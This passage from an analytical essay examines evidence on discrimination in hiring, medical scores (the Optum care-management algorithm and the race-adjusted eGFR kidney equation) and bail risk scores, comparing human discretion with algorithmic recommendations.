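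It is also uncertain whether the managers became less biased. The trial counted who was shortlisted and hired, but did not check whether managers treated equally qualified people equally. As the paper acknowledges, managers may have given different weight to their criteria or simply done what a senior executive asked. If so, the video worked more by giving managers a new instruction than by changing their attitudes. An employer may be content with that, but would need to know whether the effect lasts after executives lose interest.

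### Making bias public

Professional basketball referees appear to have changed after learning of their own bias. The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers studied National Basketball Association games from 1991 to 2002 and found that referees called more fouls against a player when the officiating crew was of a different race from his. The bias was large enough to affect the results of games. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the study widely in May 2007.

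*Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) examined later games. The bias continued in the years between the original data and the media coverage, then disappeared, so a gradual decline is an unlikely explanation. A Brookings summary of the study concludes that individual referees became unbiased once they knew about the problem, but the paper itself allows that players may have adjusted their behaviour in response to the news. These explanations are hard to separate because there was no comparison group of referees who had not heard about the study.

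Unlike most hiring managers, referees also make many decisions in public, under written rules, and anyone can count the fouls they called afterwards. A manager who hires twice a year leaves no such record, so reading about bias among managers in general gives him little reason to think that he is biased himself.

Publicity about a named employer is closer to what happened to the referees. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) named the companies from their experiment for the first time and graded 97 of them on racial bias. They gave companies different grades only where the evidence was strong. This produced three grades, with an expected 3.9% of company pairs ranked in the wrong order. The average racial gap in contact rates was 24% for companies with the worst grade and 3% for those with the best.

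They argue that publicity may work faster than enforcement, since investigations are slow and many firms continue to break the rules after paying a fine, while customers, employees and executives can react at once. This is plausible, but the report card only measures bias before publication. Sending another round of applications to the same companies would show whether the grades changed anything.

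### Hiding who the applicant is

Instead of trying to change managers' attitudes, an employer can remove names from applications so that managers don't know an applicant's race and can't hold it against them. The French public employment service tested this in a randomised trial. Firms that chose to take part received either anonymous résumés or ordinary ones with names. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) found that these firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous.

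The paper gives two explanations. The first is that the firms that chose to take part may have been those that already treated minority candidates well, in which case hiding names took away an advantage those candidates had enjoyed. The second is that recruiters who see a minority name may give less weight to a weakness such as a long gap between jobs, because they put some of it down to discrimination by other employers. Without the name, they count the gap in full. The teachers' letters in the university admissions example raised the same difficulty, since treating identical files identically repeated an unfair measurement.

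Because the firms volunteered, the trial doesn't show what would happen if a government made anonymous applications compulsory. A rule that also covered the most biased firms might well help minority candidates overall. But the trial does show that hiding names doesn't always reduce discrimination.

The usual example of success is the orchestra audition behind a screen. In 2000 the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse reported that screens made women more likely to advance and to be hired at American orchestras. They acknowledged that some of their estimates were very imprecise and that one persistent result went in the opposite direction. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman and other critics argued that the data were too noisy to support the study's famous large effects. The screens may still have worked. A jury behind a screen still hears the playing, which is most of what it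 needs to judge, while a recruiter reading an anonymous résumé loses some of the context for interpreting it.

### Fixing the criteria

A different kind of rule specifies what managers should look for and how to score it. In a structured interview, for example, every candidate answers the same job-related questions. In theory, managers are less able to rely on their impressions of a group when they have to judge everyone on the same evidence.

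Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, express this as a simple approximation:

callback gap ≈ K × E

E is the share of the evaluation that rests on employers' subjective judgement, and K reflects how much less accurate that judgement is for a minority group. If employers can decide from a test or certificate alone, E and the gap are both close to zero.

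They tested this by sending 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men in management jobs, but only 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs. This comparison can't show that discretion caused the difference, because management and office jobs differ in many other ways. So they also added a sales internship or a set of programming and data skills to some applications at random.

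In jobs with little discretion, these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points, enough to close the gap of about 2 points there, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs with a lot of discretion, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. This agrees with Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that better résumés helped applicants with African-American names less, and suggests that the problem may be confined to jobs where managers decide for themselves what a qualification is worth.

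Kline and colleagues provide some evidence against this view. Once they accounted for which company was hiring, differences between job titles were indistinguishable from chance. But they applied only to entry-level jobs at very large companies, whereas Braun and colleagues included management jobs for graduates, so discretion probably varied less in Kline and colleagues' sample.

Braun and colleagues randomised what applicants had to offer but did not change employers' procedures. They cite a study of a procedural change by David Autor and David Scarborough, in which a national retail chain introduced a standardised job test. The people it hired then stayed longer in their jobs, and the share of minority hires did not fall. This is reassuring for employers who fear that a test must exclude minorities, but it does not show that the test reduced discrimination.

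In more recent trials, software conducts the structured interview. In one of the two trials in *Better Together* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applications for a junior software engineer job to a hiring process with or without such an interview. Hiring managers then interviewed candidates without knowing which process they had come through. The trials use the managers' pass or fail decisions to measure how well each process selects candidates. To learn whether structure reduces bias, researchers would also have to compare groups of equally able candidates, and could not rely on the managers' decisions alone, since those may be biased too.

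Fixed criteria can also discriminate. Duke Power's diploma requirement was easy to verify and applied to everyone, yet it excluded most of the company's Black employees. A résumé experiment would miss this, because researchers give the fictitious Black and white applicants the same qualifications. The model in Braun and colleagues' paper likewise assumes that objective criteria are equally accurate for both groups. An employer that introduces a test or scoring sheet therefore has to check how the results relate to job performance in each group, much as it would for a hiring algorithm.

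### Changing minds and changing rules

The training studies support Mullainathan's view that hearts and minds are hard to change. People who take a course may report different attitudes, but their behaviour mostly stays the same. An employer can still change what managers do without first changing their attitudes. It can move callbacks to a central office, say which qualifications count, or send an instruction just before the decision. The advantage of software over these measures is smaller than Mullainathan suggests when he contrasts updating a program with reforming a person.

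There is still little evidence that such rules reduce discrimination. Most of it comes from comparisons between companies or jobs, and the French trial shows that a sensible rule can backfire. An employer with a scoring model could have tested the effect of removing names from past applications before removing them from new ones. With human recruiters, researchers had to run the experiment on real candidates, some of whom lost interviews as a result.

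Rules are also easiest to write for jobs with clear requirements, where Braun and colleagues found smaller gaps. For management jobs, an employer has to define good judgement or leadership before adding either to a scoring sheet, just as it would before building a model.

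## Two medical scores that were rewritten

A hospital that selects patients by medical need has to decide how to measure it. The score in Mullainathan's comparison of algorithms and people measured need by the cost of a patient's care. Another score, an equation for estimating kidney function, raised Black patients' results by a fixed percentage. Researchers produced a corrected version of each. The new kidney equation became a national rule for transplants, but it is unclear how many hospitals used a corrected care score.

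### A score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These are expensive, so hospitals use scores to choose the patients who seem to need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these scores at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the model's inputs, label and output, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

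The hospital used the score both as a default and as advice. Software automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent background information to their primary care doctor and prompted the doctor to consider enrolling them.

The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had $5,147 in medical costs the next year and white patients had $4,995.

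The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. The paper suggests other causes, such as poor transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors, but its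 data can't show how much each one contributed. Whatever the cause, the label treated care that patients had not received as care they did not need, which is label bias.

The researchers noticed the pattern during routine statistical checks while studying the effects of care-management programmes, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019).

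The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the score had left out. They replaced a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% measures how badly the score ranked people by illness, and a hospital should not expect a repaired model to reach it. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the model had to predict. It also only replaced white patients with Black ones, while a better model would bring in sicker white patients too.

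### Choosing another label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, again without race, that differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

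| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost therefore almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way had about 40% more of the chronic conditions but accounted for about a quarter less of the spending. That lower spending is a weaker reason to keep predicting cost than it looks, even for a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients, because care management saves money mostly by preventing emergencies, and total cost includes much spending that it can't prevent.

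The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

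The repair needed no new statistical method, which supports Mullainathan's view that a model can be easy to correct. But the 84% comes from a test on stored data and does not show that more Black patients received a nurse or an appointment.

Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning a model with another variable is easy, but "the hard part is: what is that other variable?" A count of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than cost, but it includes only diagnosed conditions, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may still look healthier than she is. Coots and colleagues describe a similar worry about models that predict how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans live shorter lives on average, partly because of income and where they live, so such a model may underestimate how much they would benefit from a scan.

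### How much the doctors corrected

Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading" when it was published, saying that hospitals were meant to consider the score along with other factors, most importantly the doctor's expertise. The researchers had already tested whether doctors made up for the bias by comparing the patients who entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with those whom other rules would have chosen.

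| How the hospital fills the same number of places | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| The sickest, by predicted conditions, among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| The sickest, by predicted conditions, in the whole sample | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Human review raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points over a random choice among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model that predicted illness would have raised it by 8.6 points within the same score bands. The doctors therefore made about a tenth of that correction, if they made any. The last column does more damage to Optum's argument, because the patients who enrolled had no more chronic conditions than patients picked at random from the same bands.

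Doctors were only partly responsible for these results, because enrolment also depended on where a patient's doctor practised, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and whether their insurance had been continuous. Doctors may also have had reasons for choosing a patient that diagnosis codes would not show, such as the patient's willingness to take part. Even so, the human check that the hospital relied on left the bias almost unchanged.

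This was also only one hospital. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019), asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She said it is good practice to combine several kinds of information rather than rely on cost alone. Hospitals that did so may have enrolled a fairer mix of patients, but cost would still not be a good measure of need.

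### Whether hospitals adopted the repair

Soon after the study came out, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, telling it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings. UnitedHealth publicly thanked the researchers for confirming that "the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which the study had not disputed. It is unclear how the regulators' demand was resolved. Optum had begun working with the researchers on a better version, but some hospitals might not install it, and Optum did not control its competitors' scores.

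More than four years later, Obermeyer told the US Senate's finance committee that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". He also said in his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), that many developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". But he said that letters from two senators to insurance executives had had a great impact.

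Obermeyer's testimony includes no count or product names, so it is unclear whether Optum's score was among those still in use. He was well placed to know, having worked with federal regulators and state attorneys general, but this is one expert's statement and not a survey. The number of hospitals using such scores in late 2026 is unknown.

### The race term in the kidney equation

The bias in the kidney equation was much easier to find because the equation had been published. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. This rate is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A low estimated rate (eGFR) means poor kidney function.

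An equation published in 1999 also included whether the patient was Black. Its authors justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, a claim that Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call a misconception. The 1999 equation raised a Black patient's result by 21%. Its successor from 2009 raised it by 16%:

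eGFR for a Black patient = 1.16 × eGFR for any other patient with the same creatinine, age and sex

Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same creatinine, age and sex, and the equation gives both an eGFR of 18 before adjusting for race. The white patient's laboratory report shows 18, while the Black patient's shows 20.9 (18 × 1.16). In the United States, a patient who has not started dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the eGFR falls to 20. The white patient can start at once, but the Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted result falls to about 17.2, which can take years.

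Anyone could see the race term and work out this effect, yet the term stayed in use for more than twenty years. Experts could inspect the algorithm and still disagree about whether the term was a bias. Coots and colleagues describe the wider dispute, in which some researchers argue that including race makes medical predictions more accurate for every group, while others argue that it encourages doctors to treat race as a biological fact.

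In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force of experts and patients. Some people thought that dropping race would sacrifice accuracy for politics, while others thought that dividing everyone into Black and non-Black had been unscientific to begin with. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation, refitted to patient data without race, and called on every American laboratory to adopt it immediately, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports. By 2023 about two-thirds of the laboratories in a College of American Pathologists survey had adopted it, according to *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*.

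When researchers compared the new equation with directly measured filtration rates, it gave results that were too low for Black patients and too high for other patients. Black patients gain earlier access to treatment, but some other patients may now reach a cut-off later than they should. The lower results also have drawbacks for Black people. According to a projection reprinted by Physician's Weekly, nationwide use of the equation could give 434,000 Black adults a new diagnosis of kidney disease and stop 246,000 from donating a kidney.

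### Referrals at Stanford

Stanford Health Care, a hospital and clinic system in California, switched to the new equation on December 1, 2021. Its software calculated the new result automatically, so doctors didn't have to do anything differently. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, examined whether more patients then saw a kidney specialist. They used the records of 547,194 adults from 2019 to 2023, of whom 24,373 were Black. (The 574,194 in Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024), a policy brief on the same study, appears to be a slip.)

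The new equation lowered Black patients' results by 10% on average and moved 18% of their measurements to a more severe stage of disease. It raised other patients' results by 5% on average and moved 12% of their measurements to a milder stage.

The researchers fitted the trend in referrals before the switch and tested whether the rate shifted as the new equation came into use over nine months. They also adjusted for changes in appointment wait times. The table gives their estimates for Black patients, per 10,000 patients per quarter.

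| | With the new equation | Expected with the old equation | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to a specialist | 34 | 38 | −16% (−43% to +23%) |
| Visits to a specialist | 188 | 189 | −1% (−17% to +17%) |

There is no sign of an increase in either. But Stanford referred only about 39 Black patients a quarter, so the study could easily have missed a rise of 10% or even 20%. The pandemic also disrupted care during these years. The study is good evidence against a large effect at Stanford, but weak evidence about hospitals with more Black patients.

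A small effect would not be surprising. More than half of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, where a doctor has little reason to refer a patient to a specialist. Doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure when deciding whether to refer. Those who wanted to refer more patients would have faced a shortage of appointments, since the median wait for a specialist grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023.

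### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for American transplant waiting lists, so it could require a change rather than only recommend the new equation. In July 2022 it banned race-based estimates from those rules. The ban helped people who joined the list later, but the new equation would not restore the time that patients already on the list had lost.

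The network therefore decided to backdate their waiting time. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the version released for public comment, made participation optional for hospitals. The final rule, which took effect on January 5, 2023, made it compulsory. Each transplant centre had a year to tell everyone on its waiting list about the change, identify affected Black patients and apply for their extra waiting time. A patient's waiting time could start from the date of an old test whose result was above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it.

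The old tests were hard to find. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as candidates for credit. Only 109 received credit. Another 104 had no qualifying result in the hospital's records, and the remaining 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Those who received credit gained 2.7 years on average, and one gained 21 years.

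Some of the 104 may never have had a blood test at the right time, since many patients first learn of their kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis. Others probably had results at a clinic whose records Northwestern could not access. Some clinics have reportedly deleted old results that used the race term, and patients need those results to claim the time back.

National results appeared in March 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 patients received credit between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then fell gradually at the same pace, so the later decline is little evidence that the policy had stopped working.

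The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the credited patients, about 35%, received a kidney during the study. Some of them would have received one anyway, so the rise in the transplant rate is better evidence of the policy's effect. Fewer than a third of Black candidates got any credit. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, suggested that some centres had more staff to search old records than others.

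A donated kidney can go to only one person, so moving some patients up the waiting list must move others down. The transplant rate among other patients did not fall significantly, which is reassuring, but transplants were becoming more common overall, and this may have hidden a small loss. White patients still had the highest transplant rate after the change.

### Authority over the repair and over the patient

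Optum, a private company, sold the care score to many separate buyers. The researchers could show Optum a better label but could not make hospitals use it, and New York's regulators could press only one company in one state. The kidney societies could not compel laboratories to change either, though most laboratories followed their recommendation within two years. Only the transplant network could require every centre to change, and it also made the centres look for people the old equation had harmed.

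The corrected eGFR had its clearest effect where a rule tied it directly to a benefit. Once a centre proved that a patient's result should have been 20 or below, her waiting time changed without anyone judging whether she deserved it. At Stanford, doctors received the corrected number but were free to give it little weight. A better care score would probably immediately change which patients the software put forward for scoring above the 97th percentile, but below that level its effect would depend on the doctors.

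Obermeyer proposed to the Senate that public health programmes such as Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, should pay for an algorithm only if its developer states exactly what it predicts and the algorithm proves accurate for each group on independent data. This would give the programmes some of the authority that was missing in the case of the care score. Developers could keep their code secret, because the test needs only the predictions. A company could still sell a cost model, but not to these programmes as a measure of need.

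## Bail: judges who can overrule a risk score

Like Stanford's doctors with the new kidney equation, a bail judge with a risk score receives the number automatically and decides how much weight to give it. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges often set money bail, which defendants must post to be released, and those who can't afford it stay in jail. In 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

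Bail suits a risk score better than parole does because the judge's legal task is narrow. The judge must predict whether a person, if released, will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime. Researchers call either outcome pretrial misconduct and usually count a new arrest as a new crime. Judges often make this prediction within minutes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The selective labels problem makes it hard to test whether software would do better than judges. When a judge jails a man with a low risk score, no record can show what he would have done if released. Looking only at released defendants is misleading, because the judge may have jailed the most dangerous of the low-scoring people, which would make the score look more accurate than it is.

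Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a way around part of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They studied New York City, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case, and some judges release many more people than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let an algorithm jail the 10 it considers riskiest, so it never releases anyone whose outcome is missing. They then compare misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the strict judge's 80.

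This comparison tests only the choice of which defendants to jail beyond those the lenient judge jailed. To estimate what would happen if an algorithm made every decision, the team had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The estimates would be too optimistic if judges had good reasons for jailing people that the files did not show, but the researchers still found large gains after allowing for some of this.

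The simulation took the decision away from judges altogether. Courts that adopted risk scores generally let judges overrule them.

### Kentucky's recommendation

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. If judges had always followed the recommendations that came with it, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It actually rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

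The score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An official told the judge the risk level over the phone, along with the charges and a description of the incident, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

Kentucky had used such scores for years when a law in June 2011 began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the method of calculating the score stayed the same.

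In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. She studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges required no money bail in about 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The law raised that share by roughly 15 percentage points, while decisions about high-risk defendants barely changed.

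Lenient decisions rose much more than releases, which rose by four points, probably because many people given money bail were already paying it or having it changed later. Removing the payment still helps them, but it doesn't add as many releases.

For a stricter test, Albright compared defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14. The two groups were almost equally risky, but only those who scored 13 received the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient with defendants who scored 13 than with those who scored 14. Part of this gap had other causes, because defendants who scored 14 were labelled "high risk" and more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

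Judges had previously been free to ignore the risk level, though Albright estimates that they already used it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the cases in which they did not, she estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions at the cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges were lenient in only 16% of cases there, so this was an increase of 30–40%.

The cut-off was a political choice. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, so the legislature was asking for far more leniency than judges had been showing. To match judges' existing practice, it would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4.

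### Cover against blame

The recommendation changed decisions even when it gave judges no new information. Judges could already tell that people arrested for misdemeanours were low risk if they had no risk factors, but the share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can ever prove it. In her model, a judge sets money bail when:

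chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct after a lenient decision > chance that money bail leads to detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, and the judge expects 50 units of blame if it happens. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge would count as a loss of 8 units. The judge sets money bail because the expected blame from leniency (5 units) exceeds the expected loss from money bail (4 units). If a recommendation lets the judge shift part of the blame to the legislature, and the blame for misconduct falls to 30 units, the expected blame drops to 3 and the judge decides leniently, even though the defendant's risk is still 10%.

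The Kentucky data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may also have felt a duty to follow the law or wanted to avoid giving a reason for an override. Albright cites judges in New York who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, which is anecdotal evidence that blame matters. She also cites a study of US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. But the software's predictions changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendations.

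A score's maker may defend it against concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision, as Optum did with its care score. In Kentucky, judges were free to disagree with the recommendation, but it still changed many of their decisions. A recommendation based on a badly chosen cut-off could do the same.

### Unequal use of the same advice

The advice was the same for Black and white defendants with the same score, but it increased leniency more for white defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) estimated that it raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both groups about equally. Afterwards, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to be lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants. The 2025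 version leaves out these results.

Most of the racial difference in responses to the law came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges accepting the recommendation for white defendants and rejecting it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically clear. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a few the share was over 30%. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone. A 10-point higher share of Black defendants went with a response about 4 points smaller.

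Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less protection from political criticism. That is hard to verify, since these counties also differ in size, crime and the competitiveness of judges' elections. Whatever the reason, an override rule that applied equally to every judge created a statewide racial gap because the judges used it differently.

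Individual judges may also read the same score differently for different defendants. For *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave judges descriptions of hypothetical defendants, some with a risk estimate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* reports that the estimate lowered the probability of imprisonment from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones. The judges' answers had no real consequences, and real cases contain far more information, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain.

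Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which gave judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes. Judges responded to the score, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as risky largely because of their age. Albright notes that both their study and hers found that judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

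These two departures from the score deserve different responses. A sentencing judge may reasonably think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend, and the score does not measure blame. Judges have no comparable reason to treat people with equal scores differently by race. The number of overrides at sentencing is therefore a poor measure of how well judges are doing. Their decisions are easier for researchers to evaluate at bail, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

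### Comparing judges with the score they overrule

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve on a bail risk score when they overrule it. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city's software rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only for a 6.

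Judges overrode 12% of the software's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Because the software recommended release far more often, in every 100 cases judges detained about 10 defendants it would have released and released about 8 it would have detained. These overrides nearly balanced, so judges released 83% of defendants, close to the 84.5% the software recommended releasing.

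A judge can override the software because she wants to release more or fewer people overall, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of disagreement can show that she predicts better or worse. So the researchers compared each judge with the score at her own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the same share had been released in order of their scores

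If a judge is stricter than the software but ranks defendants in the same order, the difference is zero. A positive difference means her overrides made matters worse.

Court records show the first rate but not the second, because the score would have released some people whom judges jailed. To estimate the second, the researchers again relied on the near-random assignment of cases. For defendants with scores below a given cut-off, they plotted one point per judge, showing the share the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. The records are nearly complete for a judge who released almost all of these defendants. A straight line through the points, extended to 100% release, estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off had been released.

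Of the 84.5% of defendants whom the software recommended releasing, an estimated 13.8% would commit misconduct if released. A judge who released the same share and saw 16% of them commit misconduct would have done 2.2 percentage points worse than the score. The researchers repeated the estimate with other cut-offs to match every judge's release rate.

On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants by lottery. The version by Angelova and colleagues in the Review of Economic Studies (2025) reports the same 90% and 10%.

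The finding about the score is more certain than the one about the lottery. Its standard error is about 6 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than the score is probably at least 78%. The standard error for the lottery finding is 14 points, which gives a range of about 42% to 97%. The finding about the score also held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share was 91%. A judge who tolerates missed appearances to prevent violence would have looked better in some of these tests.

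Angelova and colleagues add that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7%. This is a striking sign of how badly judges chose whom to jail, but total misconduct would still have risen slightly. The 15.9% applies only to the 83% of defendants whom judges released, so about 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct. If judges had released all 100, about 15 would have, and 17 more people would have stayed out of jail.

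The researchers also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap than the software did, and the judges who predicted better tended to be among them. In this court, then, greater accuracy did not usually come with less fairness. The better judges reduced the racial gap but did not remove it.

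### What the better judges used

To study what set good judges apart, the researchers separated judges who were at least 90% likely to be doing worse than the score from the rest. The rest are the "better judges" in the comparisons below, a broader group than the 10% who beat the score. As a group, they reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the score, while the weaker judges raised it by 3.5.

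The difference between the better judges and the rest had to come from information the software lacked. The better judges did not override the score less often, and they used the facts that went into it, such as prior arrests, in the same way. When the researchers modeled each group's decisions from those facts alone, the two models performed almost identically.

The report that judges received included some of this information. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much in predicting risk. They were more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged for aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct. The two groups also set different conditions for defendants with the same risk score.

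| Condition | Better judges compared with weaker judges |
|---|---|
| Money bail | 9.9 points less often |
| Pretrial supervision | 12.8 points more often |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | 9.3 points more often |
| No contact with a particular person | 7.2 points more often |

These conditions, such as supervision or treatment, may themselves prevent misconduct. If so, the better judges succeeded partly by helping defendants after release, and not only by predicting risk more accurately. A score that only ranks people could not reproduce that part of their success, however accurate it was.

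Weaker judges also became less likely to release defendants after handling a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 points, while the better judges showed no clear change. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and under 1 point for white defendants, and misconduct among those released did not fall noticeably. Angelova and colleagues see the drop as an overreaction to a vivid event, but Albright points out that fear of blame could also produce it.

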